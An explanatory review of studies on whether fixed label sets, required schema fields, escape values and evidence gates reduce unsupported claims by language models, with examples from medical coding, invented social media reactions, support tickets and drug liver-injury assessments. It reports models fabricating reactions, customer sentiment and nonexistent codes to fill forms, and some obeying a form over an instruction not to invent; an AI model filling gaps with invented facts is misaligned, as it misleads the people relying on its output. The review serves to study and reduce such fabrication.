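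In the experiment closest to a fixed label set, four models classified film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting the output to those two words left accuracy unchanged for three models and raised it by 0.2 points for the fourth. The models already followed the instruction, so the restriction had almost nothing to block. When the software permitted only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. The prompt still asked for the original words, so the rules excluded the expected answers and the proof no longer applied.

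### Do format rules make models reason worse?

The proof seems to contradict an earlier experiment by the group that later tested "None of the above". In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that models generally reasoned worse when they had to use a fixed format. GPT-4o-mini, for example, solved 94.6% of school mathematics problems in ordinary text and 87.0% in JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON.

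However, their comparison changed more than the permitted tokens. On the last-letter puzzle, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always put its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not influence the answer. Scores also fell sharply in some tests where no tokens were blocked. When the prompt specified the fields of the reply instead of just asking for JSON, GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems fell from 74.7% to 49.3%.

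Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it by running the same prompts with and without blocking. Across six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it without blocking. Three of the four closed models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites another analysis that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

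Enforcing a format can still greatly reduce accuracy. GPT-5.4-nano scored 88.9% on competition mathematics in free text. Its score fell by less than 3 points when the prompt asked for XML, another data format, but by 59 points when software enforced that format. The enforced format covered the model's reasoning as well as its answer, so this result does not refute the proof. Nguyen and colleagues accept that restricting the reasoning can help or hurt. In their own tests, forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually improved results but lowered one model's score by 6.6 points on a difficult set.

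A system can avoid most of this problem by letting the model reason in free text and restricting only the final label. Lee and colleagues found that separating reasoning from formatting recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Tam and colleagues found that strict formats often helped on classification tasks. In one task, models had to choose the most likely of 49 diseases from a patient's profile, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that narrowing the possible answers reduces mistakes in choosing one. But the correct answer is always one of the 49 diseases, so the task doesn't test what a model would do with a patient who has none of them.

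### What accuracy leaves out

The proof's accuracy measure counts abstentions as errors, which favours guessing. The proof shows that blocking cannot reduce the number of right answers, but not that it reduces unsupported claims.

To see the difference in the smoking example, suppose the man doesn't smoke, the grader goes by the facts about him rather than the note, and every reply other than "no" and "yes" is an abstention.

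| | Unrestricted | Only "no" and "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6% | 75% |
| Wrong | 2% | 25% |
| Abstained | 92% | 0% |
| Selective risk | 25% | 25% |
| Average score with a penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) | −0.12 | −1.50 |
| Definite claims without support in the note | 8% | 100% |

Accuracy rises from 6% to 75%, as the proof implies. Blocking multiplies the numbers of right and wrong answers by 12.5, so the selective risk doesn't change. The model is no better at telling smokers from non-smokers, and it now makes an unsupported claim every time.

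If the grader grades against the note, the right answer is "not stated". A list with only "no" and "yes" excludes it, so the proof doesn't apply and accuracy falls to zero. Adding "not stated" to the list restores the guarantee, and the probability of the right answer rises from 80% without the restriction to 91% with it. The share of "no" and "yes" answers also rises, from 8% to 9%, because they receive part of the blocked probability too. The restriction therefore reduces unsupported claims only if the blocked replies contained enough of them, such as an invented quitting date, to outweigh this increase.

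### Codes that do not exist and codes that do not apply

Medical coding is a good test of fixed label sets because software can check immediately whether a code exists. *Hybrid-Code v2* (Yu, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of error in assigning codes from ICD-10, the standard classification of diseases. A Type I hallucination is a code that doesn't exist in the official list, and a Type II hallucination is a real code for a condition the patient doesn't have.

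Looking up each code in the official list removes every Type I hallucination, meaning a code that doesn't exist. The system Yu describes does this, then applies rougher checks for evidence in the note, for negation and for whether the condition is current. It can assign only real codes, but 12% of the codes it assigned were still wrong. The distinction between nonexistent codes and real but wrong ones is more useful than the measurements. Yu works for a health technology company, and some of the comparison figures can't be right. In one setting, 90% of GPT-4's codes are listed as correct and 18% as nonexistent, which adds up to more than 100%.

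Type II hallucinations can be hard to spot. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Shing and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns I11.0 instead of I11.9. Both codes mean heart disease caused by high blood pressure, but I11.0 adds heart failure. The assigned code is valid and nearly right, but it adds a serious condition that the patient doesn't have.

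Constrained decoding would also prevent Type I hallucinations, by blocking every digit that can't continue a real code, but this could make errors harder to detect. If a model starts to write a code that doesn't exist, a simple look-up would catch the finished code. Blocking steers the model to a real code that begins with the same digits, which the look-up accepts. In ICD-10, codes that begin alike usually have related meanings, so the wrong code might be close in meaning to the right one. The digits of a SNOMED CT code don't describe the condition, so the wrong code could be unrelated to the note.

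Codes that are each valid can also contradict each other. In cancer staging, M1 means that the cancer has spread to distant parts of the body, which rules out stage I. Challa, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* that restricting individual tokens does not keep a record consistent in this way. When they had models write artificial patient records, 20.1% of the unchecked records had clinically invalid staging. Software checks removed the invalid records, but models trained on the checked records did not show a matching improvement on real lung cancer notes.

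### Choosing among five SNOMED CT codes

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) measured how often models invent SNOMED CT codes and whether a retrieved list prevents this. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 using a set of 272 hospital discharge summaries, 68 of which formed the test set.

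When the models wrote codes from memory, 11% to 19% of the codes did not exist in the current US release of SNOMED CT. This range covers three versions of the task, including one in which the researchers supplied the exact phrases to code. For every model and task version examined, at least half of the 100 phrases with the most invented codes had a valid code in the reference data. Many of these phrases were abbreviations from blood tests, such as "MCV" for the average size of red blood cells. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave such phrases a code from LOINC, a different vocabulary.

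Software can easily catch most of these errors because the last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit calculated from the others. Of the distinct codes that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote when it found the phrases itself, 24.9% did not exist and 24.8% were malformed, usually because the check digit was wrong.

To restrict the choice, Born and colleagues split the task into three steps. The model first listed the medical phrases in the note without coding them. Software then compared each phrase with the official concept names and retrieved the five most similar ones. Finally, the model received the note again with these candidates and chose one code for each phrase, or "000000000" if none was suitable.

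The researchers measured the results with F1, which combines precision, the share of assigned codes that are right, with recall, the share of the right codes that the system found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They also reported an overlap score. For each concept, this is the number of characters in the text that both the system and the reference data assigned to that concept, divided by the number that either assigned to it. A second version gives partial credit for codes with a similar meaning. Each table cell gives the result when the model found the phrases and wrote the codes from memory, then the result with five candidates.

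| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent codes | 10.9% → 0.003% | 13.6% → 0% | 17.8% → 0.003% |
| Precision | 68% → 20% | 72% → 16% | 72% → 20% |
| Recall | 55% → 25% | 45% → 23% | 32% → 25% |
| F1 | 61% → 23% | 55% → 19% | 44% → 22% |
| Overlap score | 9% → 15% | 5% → 12% | 5% → 14% |
| Overlap, with credit for similar meaning | 27% → 45% | 25% → 41% | 17% → 43% |

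The candidate list almost eliminated invented codes. Each Claude model produced just one, and GPT-5.2 produced none. The list contributed more to this than the option to enter "000000000", because one of the prompts without a list offered the same option for uncertain cases, and 19% to 55% of the distinct codes that the models wrote with that prompt still didn't exist.

Born and colleagues attribute the fall in F1 to retrieval, which they say severely limits recall, and to the models' difficulty using the search results. A search that returns five of several hundred thousand concepts will often miss the right one. The search uses only the phrase, not the rest of the note, and an abbreviation such as "MCV" may look nothing like the official name. If the right code is missing, the model can only decline or choose a wrong one. However, the researchers kept the list at five and did not try to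 optimise the search. They don't report how often the right code was among the candidates, so it is unclear how many errors came from the search and how many from the model's choice.

The fall in F1 may also be misleading, because both overlap scores rose. The F1 scores for codes written from memory seem too generous. When given the exact phrases, Claude Opus 4.6 coded 45% of them correctly, but when it had to find the phrases itself, its reported recall was 55%. Recall should have been lower, because finding the phrases adds another chance to fail. GPT-5.2 shows the same pattern, with 30% and 45%. The list clearly prevented invented codes, but it's unclear whether it made the coding better or worse overall.

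Born and colleagues also have a commercial interest, because they work for Emtelligent, which sells a rival coding system. They used a commercial medical language engine to re-annotate the summaries, and Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed 13% of the engine's annotations as errors. Emtelligent's system scored an F1 of 90% on the resulting data. Born and colleagues disclose this, say that the re-annotation clearly favours their system, and present its score as an upper limit rather than a fair comparison.

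The re-annotation affects which of several similar codes counts as right. For a creatinine value in a list of blood results, the original reference code meant "creatinine measurement", while the new one means "creatinine measurement, serum". A model that gives the more general code is now marked wrong, although few clinicians would call that answer an unsupported claim. The re-annotation doesn't affect the figures for nonexistent codes, because they depend only on the official release.

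### Better results with primary-care codes

A candidate list worked much better in de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*. The researchers tested 33 models on 437 short Brazilian Portuguese expressions, such as "dor coluna" (back pain), that people had typed into a search engine for medical codes. For each expression, software retrieved 10 to 200 candidate codes from ICPC-2, a classification for primary care, and the model chose one or returned an empty answer.

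Of the 33 models, 28 reached an F1 above 0.80 with at least one list length, and the best, GPT-4.5, reached 0.87. Most models almost never gave an invalid code. The exceptions were mainly very small models, which were also less reliable at following the answer format.

The task was easier because ICPC-2 has about 1,300 categories instead of hundreds of thousands, and the models didn't have to find the phrases in a long note. The search was also better suited, because it covered 73,563 expressions, including everyday terms and acronyms as well as official names. It usually found a suitable code, and counting only the cases where it did raised the models' best F1 scores by at most about 4%.

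The F1 scores are not comparable with those for SNOMED CT. Normally, a wrong code counts twice, as a false code and as a missing right code. De Almeida and colleagues count it only once, as a false code. They count a missing code only if the model gave no answer although a suitable candidate was on the list. If wrong codes counted twice, GPT-4.5's best score would be about 0.79.

Their definition also makes the language models look less useful than they were. Taking the first search result, without a language model, gave an F1 of 0.80. Since this method always answers, the score implies that about 67% of its codes were right. With 100 candidates, 81% of GPT-4.5's codes were right.

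Longer lists had little effect on most of the larger models, but some small models performed much worse with them. The F1 score of one model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 0.51 with 10 candidates to 0.13 with 100. Yuan and colleagues describe the trade-off for ICD-10, where a longer list is more likely to contain the right code but also includes more codes that are almost right.

De Almeida and colleagues also report that the models struggled to leave the answer blank when no candidate was suitable. One expression was just "inguinal", meaning "of the groin", which is too vague to code, but a very small Llama model chose the code for groin pain. The code was real and came from the search results, but it was still an unsupported assertion because the expression doesn't mention pain.

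Models that left more answers blank could score worse for it. The table compares two of them with ten candidates each.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned codes that were right | 82% | 70% |
| Recall, as the researchers define it | 72% | 97% |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Llama-3-70B had the higher F1, although 30% of its codes were wrong, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's F1 was lower because it often gave no answer when a suitable code was available. If the codes go straight into patients' records, GPT-4o's missing codes do less harm than Llama's extra wrong diagnoses.

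## Forms and label sets that leave no room for "unknown"

Software that stores a model's answers often needs them as a form with named fields. The developer defines the form in a schema, which gives each field a type, such as text or number. The schema can also make a field required or limit it to a fixed list of values. If a field is required, every permitted value is a definite claim, and the source doesn't contain the answer, the model can't complete the form without making an unsupported assertion.

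### The same question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested 13 models on questions that their input could not answer. The main inputs were 40 artificial social media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people had reacted. Usman kept the post and the question the same and changed only the format of the answer:

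- two to four sentences of free prose
- a form with an escape value in every field, which was "insufficient_evidence" for closed lists and null (an explicitly empty entry) for the others
- a form with required fields and no escape value

The form asked for an overall sentiment chosen from a closed list, a minimum number of themes, and a representative reaction. Software marked a form as fabricated if these fields contained concrete claims. A language model graded the prose answers, and a second grader from a different model family agreed with it in 93% of cases.

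The table shows how often the models invented a reaction. Each figure is based on 40 trials per model, or 53 for Claude Opus 4.8's two forms.

| | Free prose | Form with escape value | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open models, average | 91% | 94% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B (one of the nine) | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B (one of the nine) | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
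| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |

The GPT-5.5 results are the clearest evidence that the format matters. The model invented a reaction once in 40 prose answers, never when the form had an escape value, and every time when the fields were required. The open models usually invented a reaction even in prose, so the required fields made little difference for most of them. Gemma 4 26B used the escape value in 40% of trials, although Usman writes that all nine open models ignored it.

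Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided inventing anything by refusing to fill in the required form and explaining the problem in prose in all 40 trials. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 39 of 53. These replies are honest, but software that expects a completed form will treat them as errors. Usman concludes from the Claude results that resistance depends on training, not size. However, the three models differ in version as well as size, so the comparison can't separate the effects of training and size.

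Whether every entry was unsupported depends on the task's rules. Usman counts any claim about people's feelings as invented, but 12,400 likes are some evidence of approval. A grader who accepted implicit evidence, as i2b2 did for its "intuitive" judgments on obesity, might allow "positive" as a sentiment. Accepting implicit evidence would not justify the three themes or the quotation, because the model never saw the replies.

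### What the form guarantees and what the model decides

If a developer uses constrained decoding to enforce the required form, any completed form must contain an unsupported assertion, whichever model fills it in, because the permitted values don't include "unknown". The same was true when the discharge note didn't contain the answer and the only permitted answers were "no" and "yes".

In Usman's main test, the prompt described the form but no software enforced it. GPT-5.5 could have refused, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did, so its 100% result reflects the model's behaviour. Whether a model uses an escape value also depends on its behaviour, because the form permits both an honest entry and an invented one.

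Usman then repeated the test with constrained decoding on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Without an escape value, the models invented reactions in 98% to 100% of trials, as expected from the form's design. With escape values, all five did so in every trial. In 40 trials each, none of them used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. They used one 12 times for the level of controversy, a fourth field that did not count towards the score. One typical form gave the sentiment as positive, listed three themes and an invented reaction, and then reported insufficient evidence about controversy.

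Usman argues that the models detected the option but avoided it where using it would have meant giving no answer. The evidence for this is thin, because two of the five models accounted for all 12 uses. The same five models had also invented reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, so they may have failed to detect that the information was missing. Controversy may also be harder to guess from a post than sentiment. It is clearer that adding an escape value did not stop these models from inventing entries.

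An escape value might lead some models to leave answerable fields empty, as the "Unknown" option did in true/false logic problems. The experiments barely tested this possibility. Usman included controls with real evidence, and the four commercial models filled in every required field correctly, but those forms had no escape value.

### Closed lists and text fields

Usman's second set of inputs was 20 customer support tickets. Each ticket recorded details such as its priority and the number of earlier contacts, but in place of the message it had a note that nobody had transcribed the call. GPT-5.5 had to fill in a form with the customer's sentiment, main complaints and a representative quotation, and it treated the three fields very differently.

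| Field | Permitted entry | Invented by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sentiment | One value from a closed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | A list of text entries | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quotation | Any text | 0 of 20 |

A model can write a disclaimer in any text field, even a required one. GPT-5.5 wrote that no quotation was available, which satisfied the form without making a claim about the customer. A required name field would also allow this, since "not given" is valid text, although Usman did not test one. The sentiment list had no option for missing information, and GPT-5.5 reported that the customer was "frustrated".

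Usman treats both closed lists and lists of text entries as fields with no room for a disclaimer. The result for complaints suggests this is wrong for lists of text entries, because a model can write a disclaimer as one of the entries. The abstract's claim that GPT-5.5 quotes customers it never heard is also misleading, since the model invented no quotations in this test.

The fields also asked for different content. Inventing a customer's exact words is a more obvious fabrication than inferring frustration from repeated calls, so format alone may not explain the result. Asking for the sentiment once as free text and once from a closed list would separate the effect of format from that of content. Content clearly mattered for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which invented reactions to 90% of the social media posts but refused to fill in any of the 20 tickets. Room for a disclaimer doesn't guarantee that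 a model will avoid fabrication either, because the five open models in the enforced test invented reactions in a text field that also permitted null.

### Telling the model not to invent

In another test, Usman added an instruction not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no reaction data. In prose answers to an earlier version of the task, this reduced invention from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the instruction had no effect on four of the six models tested: GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma models. Phi-4's invention rate fell from 100% to 0% because it entered null everywhere, even though the form did not permit it. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted inventing sentiment with or without the instruction.

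Each model had only ten trials with the instruction. None of the sentiments allowed by the form complied with the instruction, so the test shows that most of these models followed the form when the two conflicted. Usman reports no results for the same instruction on a form with an escape value, where a model could obey both. A developer who has tested an instruction in ordinary chat should test it again after switching to a form.

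### Lists with no correct choice

Some systems skip text generation and return only a probability for each entry on a list. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three of these "decision models": Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. The paper is mainly about lists with several correct entries, but it also includes some with no correct entry.

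Munot built these lists from three datasets. In MetaTool, a model chooses software tools that fit a request, and in HotpotQA it chooses passages that help answer a question. The third dataset contains cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model reads the facts of a case and chooses which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights were violated. In 153 of the 1,000 test cases, none of the ten articles was violated.

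Some lists contained random entries from elsewhere in the dataset, while others kept the question's original wrong entries. Munot sent lists with and without "none of the above". Confidence in the table is the highest probability a model gave to any entry, and each range covers the three models.

| Entries, none of them correct | Mean confidence without "none of the above" | Chose "none of the above" when available |
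|---|---|---|
| Random tools | 0.74–0.79 | 93–98% |
| Original tools | 0.77–0.80 | not tested |
| Random passages | 0.49–0.71 | 100% |
| Original passages | 0.61–0.67 | 79–88% |
| Convention articles | 0.83–0.87 | 7–37% |

Part of this confidence is unavoidable. The probabilities must add up to one, so with ten entries the highest must be at least 0.10 even if all ten are wrong. The rest comes from the models, which put most of the probability on one wrong entry instead of spreading it evenly.

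The models were well calibrated on court cases with exactly one violated article, where their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of only 1 to 3 percentage points. On cases with no violation, their mean confidence was still 0.83 to 0.87, although every answer was wrong. A developer who accepted any answer with a confidence above 0.8 would probably let many of these errors through. The probabilities only compare the listed entries with each other, so they can't show that the whole list is wrong.

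Adding "none of the above" solved most of the problem when the entries were random, because those entries had nothing to do with the question. The court cases were much harder, and d1 chose the option in 7% of them, GPT-6 Luna Decisions in 17% and Jev in 37%. To choose it correctly, a model has to judge that the court rejected a complaint that may look convincing on the facts. Naming an article is also a reasonable guess for an unsure model, since about 85% of the test cases involve at least one violation. The low rates may therefore reflect difficult legal judgments more than a general tendency to avoid the option. Munot doesn't report how often the models wrongly chose the option for cases that did involve a violation, which would help distinguish these explanations.

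GPT-6 Luna Decisions can also refuse a request and return no probabilities. It refused 46% of the 31,435 random lists, some of which included "none of the above". The confidence figures exclude these refusals. When Munot resent one refused request with "none of the above" added, the model answered it. The other two models never refused, so a developer using them would get a choice from every list.

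Another way to leave room for "none" is to ask a separate yes/no question about each entry, since a model can then answer "no" to all of them. Munot tried this on examples with several correct entries and selected every entry whose probability exceeded a threshold. Even with the best threshold for each dataset, models identified the exact set of correct entries less often with separate questions than with lists in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

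### What developers' guides recommend

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide says developers must mark every field as required, though they can imitate an optional field by permitting null as well as the normal type. The guide warns that a model will always try to follow the schema, which can cause hallucinations if the input is completely unrelated to it. It suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a specific sentence then. A ticket without a transcript is a harder case than an unrelated input, because it is on the right subject and lacks only the answer.

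OpenAI's example of a field meant to permit null sets the type to text or null but lists only "F" and "C" as permitted values. Under the JSON Schema standard, null would also have to be on that list. OpenAI's software may be more lenient, but a developer who copies the pattern should check that the model can return null.

Google Cloud's *Structured output* guide is more explicit about missing information. Fields are optional by default, and making one required forces the model to provide a value. If the prompt lacks the necessary context, the model draws mainly on its training data. The guide recommends permitting null to reduce hallucinations and gives the example of a weather report that omits some details. In the sample output, the required wind speed field is null for three days, and the optional humidity field is missing on days without a figure. The guide gives no measurements of how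 well this works. Google's separate *Structured outputs* guide for its Gemini models advises developers to check the values, because an output can follow the schema and still be wrong.

The difference between a null entry and a missing field matters when someone later uses the data. In dottxt's *Optional vs null*, a missing field means that nobody asked or that the question did not apply, while null means that somebody asked but the answer is unknown. In a register of smokers, a required field with the value "not stated" would be more informative than a missing field, which leaves it unclear whether the model looked for the information. In other documentation, dottxt warns that requiring every field forces a model to hallucinate missing values, while making every field optional means that later software can't rely on any of them. It recommends requiring only the fields that an application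 cannot work without.

Technical limits can push developers towards required fields. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide gives limits of 24 optional fields per request and 16 fields with more than one type, such as text or null. For schemas that are too complex, it recommends making fields required where possible, and Google Cloud similarly suggests using fewer optional fields. A field with a closed list of values can stay within these limits if the list includes "not stated" as an ordinary text value, because the field then doesn't need to be optional or allow null. A number field can't hold "not stated", so it still needs null or a separate field that records whether the source gives a number.

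Anthropic's guide also has an example in which the model must extract data from an invoice that gives only a number, a date and a total, but the schema also requires the customer's name. The name field accepts any text, so the model could write "not given", but neither the prompt nor the schema contains that instruction.

Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* says that when a request lacks a detail that a tool requires, such as the place for a weather forecast, Claude Opus is much more likely to ask for it, while Claude Sonnet may infer a value. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives a similar warning about the Haiku models. Claude Haiku 4.5 nevertheless refused every required form about unseen replies in Usman's test, so a model's behaviour on one kind of form does not reliably predict its behaviour on another.

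### "Not documented" in clinical notes

Usman expects medical records to show the same pattern as posts and tickets but did not test them. The closest tests are the coding experiments by Born and colleagues and by de Almeida and colleagues, which both let models decline to assign a code. But assigning the right code is harder than choosing correctly from a short list such as "smoker", "non-smoker" and "not documented".

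The table uses the i2b2 smoking notes to illustrate how much an escape value could matter in such a list. It applies Usman's rates for social media posts to the 315 notes without information on smoking and assumes that the model handles the other 187 perfectly. The rates for real notes could be very different.

| Form and rate of invention | Unsupported entries | Share of all definite entries |
|---|---|---|
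| No escape value (100%) | 315 | 63% |
| Escape value, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (90%) | about 284 | 60% |
| Escape value, Gemma 4 26B (60%) | 189 | 50% |
| Escape value, Claude Opus 4.8 (9%) | about 28 | 13% |
| Escape value, GPT-5.5 (0%) | 0 | 0% |

The zero for GPT-5.5 comes from only 40 trials. Usman's 95% confidence interval extends to 9%, and a 9% rate would again mean about 28 unsupported entries.

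A clinical test would also have to measure over-abstention, because a program that entered "not documented" for every note would make no unsupported claims but would miss every smoker.

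## Supplying source documents and requiring answers to rest on them

A model can correctly enter "not documented" only if it can identify what the source contains. If nobody has picked a source document in advance, developers can use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The search can miss the relevant document, or return text on the right subject that doesn't answer the question. The model then has to detect that the answer is missing, unless an evidence gate checks for this instead.

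### An evidence gate for liver injury

Some medicines damage the liver in a small number of patients, and the public evidence may be a few case reports. If a search finds no reports, the drug may be safe, or it may be too new for anyone to have written about it. In *Confident but unsupported*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models take missing evidence as a sign that a drug is safe.

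The study used 47 drugs chosen as a stress test, so its rates don't describe drugs in general. Twenty-two were established drugs, of which 12 carry a "harmful to the liver" label in reference data linked to the US Food and Drug Administration and 10 served as harmless controls. The other 25 were recent or little known. Five models assessed every drug three times in each of two modes, giving 1,410 responses.

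In closed-book mode, the prompt contained only the drug's name and a risk scale from 0 to 100. The answer form had a field for abstaining. The gated mode worked as follows:

1. Software retrieved titles and abstracts from PubMed, a large index of medical research, and kept those that matched the drug's name and concerned liver injury.
2. It sorted them into classes, such as direct clinical evidence, laboratory evidence, and liver problems that the abstract doesn't attribute to the drug. It removed any record that mentioned the reference databases, because these contain the labels used for grading.
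3. It put the remaining text into the prompt, along with the number of records that counted as direct evidence.
4. If that number was zero, the prompt ordered the model to abstain or answer "uncertain", and forbade it to treat missing evidence as a sign of low risk. Otherwise the model could assess the risk, but could cite only the supplied records.

The count was zero for 38 drugs and at least one for the other nine. In the table, a confident low-risk answer has a risk score of at most 25 and a stated confidence of at least 70 out of 100. A definite category is "low", "moderate" or "high", as opposed to "uncertain".

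| Model | Abstained without direct evidence, closed-book | Same drugs, gated | Harmful drugs (of 12) with a confident low-risk answer, closed-book → gated | Gave a definite category when direct evidence was supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33% | 100% | 6 → 0 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 100% | 8 → 0 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 100% | 12 → 0 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% | 100% | 12 → 0 | 96% |
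| Qwen3.6-35B | 5% | 100% | 12 → 1 | 26% |

The gate also stopped unfounded warnings. Two models rated some of the harmless controls as high-risk in closed-book mode, but no model did in gated mode.

The 100% figures measure how reliably the models followed an instruction, as Shi and colleagues stress. The sorting software detected that evidence was missing, and the models then did what the prompt said. A program that skipped the model whenever the count was zero would score the same. Following instructions reliably is still useful. Models followed the safety prompt of Handler and colleagues much less reliably, and that prompt required them to judge their own confidence, which a count of zero does not.

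The closed-book answers were unsupported by the PubMed records, but they weren't necessarily wrong. The models never saw those records, so they could not have known which drugs lacked them, and they may have learned about a drug's safety in training. They abstained on 8% to 49% of the recent or little-known drugs and on none of the ten harmless controls, which is roughly what one would want from models that abstain when they know less.

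### Cautious wording, retrieved text and evidence labels

The gated prompt differed from the closed-book prompt in several ways, so Shi and colleagues ran further versions of the prompt on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-35B to separate the effects of those differences.

Stronger wording about uncertainty, without any documents, made the two models abstain more often, but they still rated some harmful drugs as low-risk. Adding the PubMed text without the evidence labels made the models abstain much more often on drugs that lacked direct evidence. Keeping the gate's instructions but removing the explicit count produced results similar to those of the full gate.

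The number itself therefore mattered little. The retrieved text had a large effect even without labels, which suggests that the two models could often detect that it contained no direct evidence. But these two were the cheapest to run, and the other three might have behaved differently.

The researchers also tested whether the models were refusing by habit. They added reference database entries to the prompts for 32 drugs, and both models stopped abstaining on all 32.

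### What the gate missed

A gate depends on the search that supplies its evidence. Shi and colleagues later searched PubMed again, then selected and read 78 records that the original search might have missed. They found direct evidence in 18 of them, covering five more drugs. So the original search had found direct evidence for only 9 of the 14 drugs that had it (64%), and 13 of the 31 relevant records (42%). The true shares may be lower, because the second search also covered only titles and abstracts, not full articles or product labels.

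Four of the five missed drugs were on the list of harmful ones. The models abstained on them as instructed. Their reply, "the supplied records do not say", was accurate, but a doctor could easily misread it as "no evidence exists". Better instruction-following cannot fix this, just as it cannot help a model choose a medical code that the search left off its list.

The gate also had a drawback for the nine drugs with evidence. No model abstained outright on any of them, but Qwen3.6-35B, which had been the least likely to abstain in closed-book mode, gave a definite category in only 7 of 27 responses and answered "uncertain" in the rest. Even when the supplied text included the reference databases' own entries, it rated harmful drugs as moderate or high risk only 26% of the time, compared with 100% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An "uncertain" rating may be fair if the evidence is a single case report,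 but it doesn't help much if the databases have already classified the drug as harmful.

Every response that cited records cited only those supplied. In 91% to 100% of these responses, the models' grading of the evidence matched the labels given in the prompt, so this again measures how well the models followed the prompt more than how well they judged the evidence.

Two experts reviewed a hand-picked sample of the responses. One considered the risk category reasonable in all 24 closed-book low-risk answers, and the other in 22. The second expert objected to the reassurance in three answers. One gave the blood pressure drug aliskiren a risk score of zero with high confidence, though the "low risk" category was defensible. The other two concerned the anaesthetic bupivacaine, for which doctors have reported rare liver injuries. The reference labels only divide drugs into harmful and harmless,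 and the harmful group includes widely used medicines such as metformin and cetirizine, so a low-risk answer can contradict the label and still be sensible.

Both experts also agreed with all 15 of the gated abstentions they saw. The two judgements are compatible because an answer from general medical knowledge has to meet a different standard from one based on a fixed set of abstracts. But they change the meaning of the main result, because many of the confident low-risk answers that the gate removed were probably reasonable, even though the supplied records did not support them. The sample was too small and selective to show how many were dangerous.

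### Noticing missing evidence without being told

A harder test gives the model irrelevant evidence without telling it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, using 300 real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. In the normal condition, the model received the fact-checkers' notes on the claim, mixed with notes written for other claims. In the withheld condition, it received only notes for other claims, chosen for their similar wording.

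The model had to answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" or "not enough information". The researchers instructed it to use only the supplied text, not to fill gaps from memory, and to choose "not enough information" if evidence was missing or partial. The prompt did not indicate whether evidence was missing. The researchers ran the condition with evidence withheld on two sizes of the open model Qwen 3.5.

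| | 9 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts with the evidence | 186 of 300 | 156 of 300 |
| Claims decided with the evidence | 203 | 146 |
| Claims decided without it | 43 | 21 |
| Of these, agreed with the fact-checkers | 27 | 17 |

Removing the evidence cut the number of claims each model decided by about four-fifths or more, but the models still decided 14% and 7% of the claims. Most of these verdicts agreed with the fact-checkers, far more than random guessing would produce. Either the models remembered the claims from training, despite the instruction, or some of the notes for other claims were relevant to them. The study's results don't show which explanation is right, so not all of these verdicts are clear errors.

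The larger model was more cautious in both conditions, which made it less accurate when the evidence was present. One claim said that two named men had thrown bacon at a mosque and gone to prison for eight months. The supplied note confirmed the act and the sentence but did not name the men. The smaller model answered "supported", as the fact-checkers had, and the larger one answered "not enough information". The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so on a strict reading the larger model was right. Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that the models did not distinguish the two conditions and differed only in how readily they decided. The first part of that conclusion goes too far, because the models made far fewer decisions without the evidence.

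Requiring a quotation did not solve the problem. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure in which models propose findings with exact quotations, software checks that the quotations exist, and another model call judges what each quotation shows without knowing which side proposed it. With the small model in every role, this procedure still decided 38 claims without the evidence. For example, it ruled that the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals was false. As proof, it cited a genuine quotation from a note about an unrelated story, which traced a statement to a prank website called React 365.

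### Related text that does not contain the answer

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) distinguishes cases where inadequate evidence is easy to notice, because it is blank or off-topic, from hard cases, where it concerns the claim but is incomplete. In hard cases, a model can mistake text on the same subject for support. A test that uses only blank or unrelated text may therefore overestimate how well a model will do with real search results.

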